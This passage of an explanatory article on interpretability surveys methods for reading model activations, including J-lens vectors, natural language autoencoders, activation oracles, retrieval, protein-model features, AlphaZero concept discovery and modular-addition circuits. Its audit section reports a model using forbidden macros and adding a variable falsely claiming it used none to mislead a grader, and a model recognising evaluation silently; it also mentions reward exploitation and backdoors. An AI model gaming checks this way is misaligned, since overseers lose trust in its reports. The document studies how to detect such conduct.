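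One swap can also change the answers to several different questions. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question templates covering countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Most failures occurred when the original concept was already weak in the lens, especially for numbers.

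Only about 25 J-lens vectors are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of activations that can be formed by adding a small number of these vectors with positive weights. J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations at the layers they measured, but multi-step reasoning relies heavily on it. In another test, they represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split the representation into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part, which held 10 to 15% of the representation's variance, changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping only the remainder changed it in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed.

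#### One token at a time

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. A metallurgist would face the same problem with "grain boundary segregation". A concept spread thinly over many tokens might not be recognisable at all.

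*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to phrases. The method derives a direction from each candidate phrase and compares it with the activation. This enlarges the vocabulary, but the method can still score only the candidate phrases.

The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other, and Gurnee and colleagues call it a "bag of concepts". For a fast-cooled casting, it might contain "boron", "fast" and "crack" without showing whether boron raises or lowers the risk of cracking. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether these were noise, concepts without a single-token name, or content they failed to recognise.

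### Natural language autoencoders

Whole sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two further language models for each model they study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, and training minimises

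$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\Big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The design resembles a sparse autoencoder with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of feature strengths. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that give a smaller error. The researchers report the score as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a pair that always guesses the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

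This score does not require the description to be true, or even to be in English. When the researchers started training from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. They solved this with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and described what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The researchers first trained both halves of the NLA on these descriptions, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a further penalty that discourages wording the reconstructor can exploit but people cannot understand.

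The descriptions therefore begin as one model's guesses about what another model is doing, and it is unclear how far training corrects them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which some NLAs started from plausible explanations and others from implausible ones, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. Reinforcement learning lowered the share of plausible explanations from 21% to 7.6% in the first group and raised it only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the second. The researchers think this would cast doubt on NLAs if it holds at larger scale. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who worked with much larger models, found that scores on five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information rose during training.

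#### What NLAs found in audits

Anthropic has used NLAs in safety audits before releasing models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. This suggested that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and the researchers later found such examples in the data.

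In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used macros after being told not to, then added a variable declaring that it had used none. Descriptions of its internal states presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. In tests of Opus 4.6, descriptions referred to being evaluated in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's written output never mentioned being evaluated.

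The Russian case is the strongest evidence because the training data confirmed it. Nobody can check directly whether Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested, so the researchers showed that the measure rose and fell as expected. For example, it fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic. They also edited descriptions and fed them back through the reconstructor. When they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description of a half-written couplet and changed related words to match, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

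Many specific claims in NLA descriptions are false. For example, the description of an activation from a text on Korean royal history included the name of a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and microscope AI would depend on those claims.

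Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce the false claims by rewarding true statements. This worked when done briefly at the end of training, but over a whole run it made the descriptions vague. They also found that all their tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about the model's mental arithmetic and about the period in which a book was written, while reconstruction kept improving. Repeating part of the original text can help to rebuild an activation just as well as explaining it.

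### Activation oracles

An NLA describes an activation without being given a question, whereas an activation oracle answers questions about it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation to the residual stream at each placeholder, scaled to match the length of the vector already there. The oracle then answers in ordinary text.

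The researchers trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. It had to answer questions about the instructions behind a conversation, make yes-or-no judgements about a text, or predict the words before or after the activations. Its training included no models with secrets, but the researchers tested it on such models. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. When asked directly for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, models had learned facts about invented people, and the prompt gave only a person's name. The oracle recovered about 14% of the facts from open models and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5, while a model with no oracle training recovered about 5% from the open models.

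Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and does not indicate when its answers are uncertain. A question also gives the oracle clues to the answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represented the user's native language could name a likely language without using the activation much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to unprompted descriptions. Rewording a question changed the scores of oracles they trained by up to 10%.

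### Reading an activation or recalling a similar one

Retrieval does nearly as well as this training, and sometimes better. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, built a system called HARP that trains nothing. It stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with the text around it. A language-model agent, which never sees the text behind the activation it must explain, then works in a loop:

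1. It looks up the stored activations most similar to the target and reads their passages.
2. It guesses a common theme and averages the matching activations to get a direction for that theme.
3. It removes this direction from the target and searches again with what is left.

For a casting, the first search might return passages about nickel alloys. With that theme removed, the next might return passages about slow cooling.

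HARP found more of the main concepts in legal summaries and Wikipedia passages than either an activation oracle or an SAE. It was also better at telling whether a given concept was present. When the wrong examples were closely related to the right ones, HARP scored 0.856, the oracle 0.756 and the SAE 0.693, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. HARP's results on secrets were mixed, although the paper's abstract lists them among the tasks where it did better. HARP identified the gender a model had learned to assume for its user 94% of the time, against 91% for the oracle. On secret words, the oracle was right 80% of the time and HARP 73%. The marking was more generous than Karvonen and colleagues used, since "music" counted as a correct guess for "song".

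HARP's score on secret words came from a single search of its database. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore suggest that SAEs and oracles work like a "lossy database", a compressed store of the text they trained on. HARP's database held few legal documents, so HARP did badly on the legal summaries until they added some. An oracle or SAE with the same gap would need retraining.

All these methods use the activation, because they cannot see the text behind it, but their explanations may also draw on the explaining model's own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues have good evidence that an oracle can do more than repeat what it already knows. They trained each oracle on the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned new facts, which the oracle's own weights did not contain.

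The evidence for NLAs is weaker. In one test with a planted behaviour, an NLA helped an auditing agent discover that a model was exploiting flaws in its training rewards, and some descriptions named the fictitious study from which the model had learned about those flaws. But the verbaliser started as a copy of that model, so it may have supplied the study's name from its own memory. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports explanations that drew on the verbaliser's own processing rather than that of the model under study. The alloy laboratory could reduce this risk by training an NLA on the original language model and using it on the version that has learned from the casting records. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction is only slightly worse when an NLA is used on a lightly retrained model.

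Even a cleaner test of this kind would not show whether a translator can describe something that its training text does not. The secrets in these experiments were ordinary words, such as "gold" and "moon", which appear in any large collection of text. Balasubramanian and Feizi call for benchmarks that require such descriptions. Without them, there is little reason to trust a translator on a concept that people have no word for. HARP at least returns the passages and the direction behind each answer, so a metallurgist could examine the castings and reject the label.

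### Processing that a model cannot report

A model may use information that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. When the model continued a passage, it broke the line at about the right place, so it must have tracked the number of characters. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the break. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46. This time numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same change made the model answer 65.

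They obtained a similar result with language. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also describes suppressing the J-space more broadly, by deleting the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on multi-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. The paper compares the remaining abilities to automatic processing in people, such as speaking grammatically without thinking about grammar.

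This result is a concern for the laboratory. Training on millions of casting records rewards good predictions without requiring reasons, much like the training that teaches a model to break lines. The knowledge that lets the model beat existing theories may therefore be automatic and absent from the J-space. The line-length experiment also suggests a remedy, since asking the model a question brought the number into the lens. An inspector could ask the model what distinguishes two castings and read its activations as it answers, although this approach worked for line length because numbers have names.

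If a model can answer such a question, the laboratory may need a translator only to check the answer against the internals. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the activations held information it could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B. As models become better at stating what they know, translators will be less useful for questions like these.

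The remaining advantage would lie in knowledge that even a strong model cannot state, and translators are least dependable there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, and an NLA might miss it too, although methods that examine the model's mechanisms can detect it. An NLA also cannot show how the network combines its representations from one layer to the next. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test in which NLAs and several other methods that read activations were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The alloy rule is this kind of claim, since it describes how the prediction would change if the casting cooled faster.

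## Finding concepts that people have no word for

If the alloy network outperforms the theories because it has learned a quantity that no metallurgist has defined, translating its activations into text can only produce the closest existing words. Probes are even more limited, because training one requires examples labelled with the property it should detect, which somebody must already have named.

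An inspector looking for something new has to start without labels, and use existing knowledge only to rule things out. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect activations on many inputs.
2. Decompose them into units without using labels.
3. Set aside the units that match known concepts.
4. Rank the rest by how much they affect the network's output.
5. Characterise the units at the top of the ranking.
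6. Test whether a person can use what the units represent.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) applied a version of this procedure to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

### Choosing inputs and finding units

If nearly all the alloy records describe routine castings, a dictionary will mostly contain fine distinctions among routine castings. The laboratory would do better to concentrate on castings where the network is right and the theories are wrong. Schut and colleagues did something similar with two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, by keeping only the positions in which the two preferred different moves. AlphaZero had probably learned the ideas behind those differences late in training.

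A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for the second step, but Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that unfold over several moves. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers looked for a direction v that was more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one:

$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \le T$$

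Here $z_t^{+}$ is the activation t moves into the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same point in the rejected line, and T is the length of the line. The method favours directions that meet the condition using few of the layer's numbers. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The calculation uses no human labels. The method does assume that a concept is a direction, and the researchers accept that they may have missed concepts that are not.

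Any decomposition will return units, whether or not the network has learned anything. Simon and Zou (2024) showed this in *InterPLM* with ESM-2, a protein language model whose tokens are amino acids. They trained sparse autoencoders on the real model and on a copy with shuffled weights. The shuffled copy produced no features that matched the more complex biological concepts they tested, but it produced hundreds that tracked individual amino acids, which reflect the data rather than anything the network learned. The alloy laboratory could run the same check and distrust any unit that also appears in a shuffled copy of its network.

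### Setting aside what people already know

Protein models are a good place to study the third step because biologists keep large databases of what they know. Simon and Zou compared the 10,240 features in each of ESM-2's layers with Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, and found a match for fewer than 20% of them.

The figure depends heavily on how researchers define a match. One common measure combines precision P, the share of the feature's activity that falls inside the concept, with recall R, the share of the concept that the feature covers:

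$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

One ESM-2 feature fires on two positions in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. It never fires elsewhere in the test set, so its precision is 1. But the relevant part of the protein is hundreds of amino acids long, so recall is only 0.011 and $F_1$ is about 0.02. An inspector would label the feature unknown. Simon and Zou instead measured recall as the share of these enzymes in which the feature fires. It fires in all of them, which raised $F_1$ to 1.

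Other groups have used different rules for labeling features. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold and what they do. It reports labels for 13.7% of the features in one of the model's dictionaries, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. To be labeled, a feature needed only one statistically significant association with any of five databases, and 39,284 of the 82,525 active features had none. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), agents built on GPT-5 wrote a label for every feature in a dictionary for another protein model.

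| Source | Model | Features | Share labelled | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou | ESM-2 | 10,240 per layer | Under 20% | Match with Swiss-Prot |
| *RumiFold* | RumiFold | 16,384 | 13.7% | Match with Swiss-Prot |
| *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* | Geneformer | 82,525 | 52.4% | Any significant association in five databases |
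| *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* | ESMC | 16,384 | 100% | Descriptions by GPT-5 agents |

A feature that matches no database annotation may still represent a known concept. One unmatched ESM-2 feature detects a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot does not annotate. Databases of short protein motifs also have gaps, and *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main one had only about 350 curated entries by 2025.

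So far, the most dependable result has been filling in labels missing from protein databases. Simon and Zou found a protein that strongly activated a feature for the "Nudix box", a known motif, but had no label for it in Swiss-Prot. A second database confirmed that the protein contains the motif. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) automated this kind of search and identified at least 491 missing labels for protein shapes.

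Candidates for new knowledge are at an earlier stage. Simon and Zou used one feature to propose binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, but said these needed further validation. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports features associated with heat resistance in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. These features pointed to known stabilising parts of the molecule and to some that nobody had characterised. Experts had to interpret each feature by hand.

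Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* suggests that scientific models may contain frameworks beyond current human understanding. One piece of evidence it cites is that researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model of DNA. This shows that Evo 2 had learned something real, but it was something biologists already knew.

### Measuring novelty

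Chess has no database of concepts, so Schut and colleagues compared games. They recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and on the same number from human games, and reduced each collection to basis vectors, a set of directions from which the activations can be rebuilt. They then tried to rebuild each candidate concept v from k basis vectors of either kind:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

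The vectors $u^h$ come from human games and $u^a$ from AlphaZero's. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, human games vary in the first two, and AlphaZero's games vary in the first and third. Rebuilding the concept (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the human vectors leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64, and rebuilding it from AlphaZero's leaves no error, so its novelty score is 0.64. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its novelty score was positive for every k they tried.

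The score can miss a new combination of familiar elements. In the same example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) scores −0.64 because human games vary along both of its directions, even if no player has combined them that way. The alloy rule may well be such a combination. The score can also be high for an idea that players already know, if it rarely appears in human games because they reject it.

Filtering for novelty alone would also keep many useless concepts, since many of the candidates applied to only a single chess position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that best expressed the concept. This student trained on some of those positions and was then tested on others. It learned the concept more slowly when trained on random positions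 instead. The teaching test removed 97.6% of the concepts, and the novelty score removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

A student that shares AlphaZero's design may pick up ideas that a person cannot. After studying examples of the surviving concepts, four grandmasters each found AlphaZero's move more often in new puzzles, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is encouraging but weak evidence about how often such teaching works.

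### Ranking what is left

Most unmatched units will probably be noise or trivia. Silberg and colleagues searched 10,240 features for ones that consistently picked out similar structures in unannotated proteins from environmental samples, and found only 615. The alloy network might have units for a supplier's file format or the order of columns in a table.

Researchers can use interventions to rule out units that the network ignores. Simon and Zou studied features that respond to the amino acid glycine where it recurs at every third position. When they increased such a feature's activation at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three places along. When Schut and colleagues strengthened a concept's direction inside AlphaZero, it solved more puzzles on that theme, at least for the concepts they had located most accurately.

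Such effects are hard to turn into a ranking, because an average over all inputs favours units that matter a little everywhere. Suppose a unit shifts the predicted risk of cracking by 40 points in one casting out of a thousand and has no effect on the others. Its average effect is 0.04 points, so a unit that shifts every prediction by one point would rank above it, even though the first unit may be the discovery. The laboratory could instead rank units by their largest effect, or by their effect on the castings that the theories get wrong. A high rank still doesn't make a unit worth knowing about, because a unit that responds to the supplier's file format could rank high too.

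### The labelling trap

The inspectors now have a short list of influential units that match no known concept, and the obvious next step is to have a language model describe them. A discovery is most likely to be lost at this step, because the model writes descriptions in the vocabulary it has and will tend to label a new concept as the nearest old one. For example, GPT-5 agents sorted the features in the ESMC dictionary into 14 categories, such as binding sites and structural motifs, and left no feature without a description. Some of those features may represent things that biologists have never defined, but the labels don't show which ones.

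Testing the labels gives only limited assurance that they are right. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write descriptions of 1,200 features and use them to predict how strongly unseen proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72, which is good for an automatic method, and accuracy hardly depended on whether the feature had a match in Swiss-Prot. But that correlation accounts for only about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Claude could also read the database records of the test proteins, so it may sometimes have done well by recognising a familiar protein family.

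A unit in a model trained on alloys might respond to sulphur only when the casting cools quickly and contains little manganese. The label "high sulphur" would predict its activity fairly well, but would leave out the dependence on cooling rate and manganese that makes the unit interesting.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for new words partly for this reason. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit OpenAI researchers found in 2017 whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Writing its name as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine" would remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

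Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if people could describe anything with enough existing ones, because long descriptions are hard to think with. Someone without the word "house" would struggle to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". For microscope AI, how much this matters depends on how much knowledge people want to extract. A paragraph would be enough to explain a single rule about alloys, but a concept that appears in dozens of rules needs a name.

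### Conveying a concept without an existing word

The simplest way to convey an unnamed concept is to show examples of it, as Schut and colleagues did with chess puzzles. But the examples always have several things in common, and someone studying them may mistake the most familiar one for the concept.

Comparing similar cases narrows down what an unnamed concept could be. In one of the chess puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but the advanced pawn made a later queen sacrifice work. For alloys, the inspectors could look for pairs of castings that are alike in almost everything except the unit's activity. Such pairs may not exist in the records, and the network's response to invented castings is less reliable.

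#### New tokens

A language model can also learn a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. They trained only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the network's input. Each training prompt was an ordinary question followed by a request for an answer of the new kind, and it came with one response that had the intended property and one that did not.

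The researchers did this for seven simple properties, including flattery, brevity and wrongness. On average, a token moved the model 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the training examples. They also asked the model what its new words meant. Although it had never seen a definition, it described the token for wrong answers as standing for "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

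To check these explanations, they replaced the token in the prompt with the model's own description and measured the behaviour again. Longer descriptions, which a stronger model had condensed from the answers to twelve questions, covered 83% of the distance, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonyms.

Some of the synonyms worked for no reason a person could see. One token stood for single-sentence answers, and the model listed "lack" among its synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. They are a problem for microscope AI because a description can pass this test without helping a person understand the concept.

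In most of these experiments, people also chose the properties and taught them to the model, whereas microscope AI would require people to learn from the model. The property closest to a machine's concept was "likely", which describes an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. The new token produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. So a token can capture a property that is hard to put into words, which is useful for controlling a model, but people would still need to find out what the property is to learn from it.

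#### Dialogue

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the model teach a person over a long conversation, keeping track of what the person understands and choosing its explanations to fit. They borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks they can do with guidance but not yet alone. In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It could then introduce a concept under a made-up name, "super_chess_37", and design puzzles around it.

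Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour, and that the approach depends on a cooperative model. The approach is also hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of the method and no two conversations are alike. It poses a further problem for microscope AI, because a lesson is itself an output of the model. To limit the risk, Kim and colleagues suggest questioning the model while changing its internals, so that researchers can compare its explanations with the effects of the changes. The alloy laboratory could likewise treat a lesson as a guess about a unit that it can inspect.

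### Predicting unseen cases

The best test of a person's idea of a unit, however they formed it, is whether they can predict the unit's activity on new cases. A metallurgist would study examples of the unit's activity, receive the compositions and cooling histories of 40 new castings, and mark the ones that should activate it. The inspectors would then run the network on those castings and compare the results with the metallurgist's predictions.

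*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) shows, using image models, that the design of the test matters. In an older version, people saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely did, then chose which of two new images would activate it. The researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones that moderately activated the unit and carried little information. People should have dropped to chance, 50%, but they scored 60% on one model and 54% on another, apparently by working out what the unit did not respond to. When the researchers measured each model against its own baseline, their ranking reversed.

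Instead of making a choice, people therefore clicked on the part of a new image where they thought a feature was active, or described the feature in their own words. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since they felt surest about the features of DINOv2, a model from Meta, but were worst at locating them.

For the alloy unit, the laboratory should add a second group of metallurgists who receive only the nearest existing word, such as "sulphur". If the second group predicts the unit's activity as well as the group that studied examples, the concept is probably not new. If the second group does worse, the difference measures how much the word leaves out.

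The new cases should also come from unfamiliar kinds of data. One feature in Evo 2 was associated with prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *LAMBDA*, a later benchmark, tested the feature as a detector and found that it marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy or irrelevant signals in others. It scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while a classifier trained on the same model scored 0.680. If a feature for a familiar concept is this unreliable, a few well-chosen examples are weak evidence about a feature for an unfamiliar one.

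Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports a related doubt, that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Predicting a unit's activity is a partial substitute, because each prediction about a casting can be checked against the network. However, the article adds that scientists would probably be dissatisfied with a skill they could not fully explain to their peers. A metallurgist who can recognise the concept but cannot say how has much the same limitation as the network.

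### Whether more capable models have more readable concepts

Olah expected concepts to become crisper as models improved, up to roughly human level. Colin and colleagues tested this with six image models. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from captions or from images alone. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On a scale where random guessing scores 50, people scored 86 at locating the features of the larger labelled-image model. They scored between 71 and 80 on the foundation models, which were the same size as that model and classified images better.

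Six models are too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship, so the data don't establish the researchers' conclusion that capability and readability are unrelated. All six correlations between readability and performance at classifying or segmenting images were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, though none was statistically significant. On a third task, grouping the parts of an object, the correlations were close to zero. The results don't support the hope that more capable models will have more readable concepts, and they are consistent with a modest trade-off between the two.

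Two other properties did go with readability. Features were easier to understand when they responded to a small region of an image, and when the model grouped objects into the same broad categories as people do. The second finding is discouraging for microscope AI, since a concept that people lack is unlikely to follow their categories. The first is more hopeful, because developers may be able to train models to be easier to read. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored 79.6, while its predecessor DINOv2 scored 71. But people already recognise everyday objects well, and the study doesn't show how readable features would be if they represented things people don't know.

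## Recovering the reasoning that connects concepts

When Hubinger published his account of microscope AI in 2019, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes commented that he hoped Olah's team would extract the causal and compositional relationships between features as well as the features themselves, because people need those relationships to work out what would happen if something changed. He imagined an interface that would search a model's causal pathways for a way to reach a desired result. Hubinger replied that the team was working on it.

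A list of the alloy network's concepts would not reveal that boron's effect depends on cooling speed. The reasoning that connects those concepts would explain why it does. For example, the explanation might be that fast cooling traps the last liquid in thin films between the grains, and boron keeps those films liquid for longer, so the casting tears as it shrinks. A metallurgist could use this to predict the effect of adding boron to a slow-cooled casting. They could also test each step to see whether it is wrong, which a list of concepts would not allow.

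### A network that learned to add

One of the most complete extractions so far comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network received two numbers and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

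The researchers worked out how it did this:

1. The network turns each input into points on circles. For a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, it represents a as $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for b. This network relied on five values of k, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP parts add the two angles. If x stands for $w_k a$ and y for $w_k b$, they use the school identities

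$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c and add up the frequencies:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ sets how much each frequency contributes. If c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

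For 100 + 30, with equal weights of 1, the answer 17 scores 5 and its neighbour 18 scores about −2.0. A single frequency would not separate the answers reliably. With k = 14 alone, 25 scores 0.998 and almost ties with 17, but with all five frequencies, 25 scores only 1.4.

This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The researchers then tested it by intervention:

- Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, and deleting any other frequency did no harm.
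- Deleting everything except the five frequencies reduced the network's loss by 70%.
- Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged.
- Removing the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines from the MLP's activity made the network do worse than a uniform guess.

Together these tests show that the formula is sufficient and necessary for the network's performance, which is more than most extractions establish. But the researchers knew the right answer to every problem, could run every possible input, and recognised the identities from school trigonometry. Even with these advantages, which someone inspecting the alloy network would lack, the analysis took a great deal of manual work.

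For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training pairs and had learned no general rule. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the circuit described above, while its performance on unseen pairs barely changed. A model's test scores are therefore an imperfect guide to whether it contains a rule worth extracting.

#### The Clock and the Pizza

Similar networks can apparently solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the Clock because it adds angles, as the hand of a clock does. Adding angles requires multiplying numbers derived from a by numbers derived from b. They also trained a transformer with constant attention, so it could not do this multiplication, and it used a method they named the Pizza.

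The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, which lies inside the circle. Its horizontal coordinate is

$$\frac{\cos(wa)+\cos(wb)}{2} = \cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

and the same pattern holds for the vertical one. The network works out which "slice" contains the midpoint, and its score for each frequency is

$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

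The score still peaks at the right answer, but the first factor makes it weaker when a and b are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the method can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network compensates by using several circles at once. When the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

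Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analyzed a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, rather than one at a time. In both networks the inputs to these neurons formed the same filled disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract method for all these networks. In this method, each frequency narrows down the possible answers until only one is left, much as a few remainders can identify a number.

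Researchers all find circles at the start of the computation and scores that peak at the correct sum at the end, but they disagree about what happens in between. Someone who only wanted to learn modular addition could ignore that disagreement, but someone who believed the Clock account would wrongly expect the network to be equally confident about every pair of inputs. A similar mistake about the alloy network could lead someone to trust its rule for exactly the castings where the rule is weakest.

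### Tracing one answer through a large model

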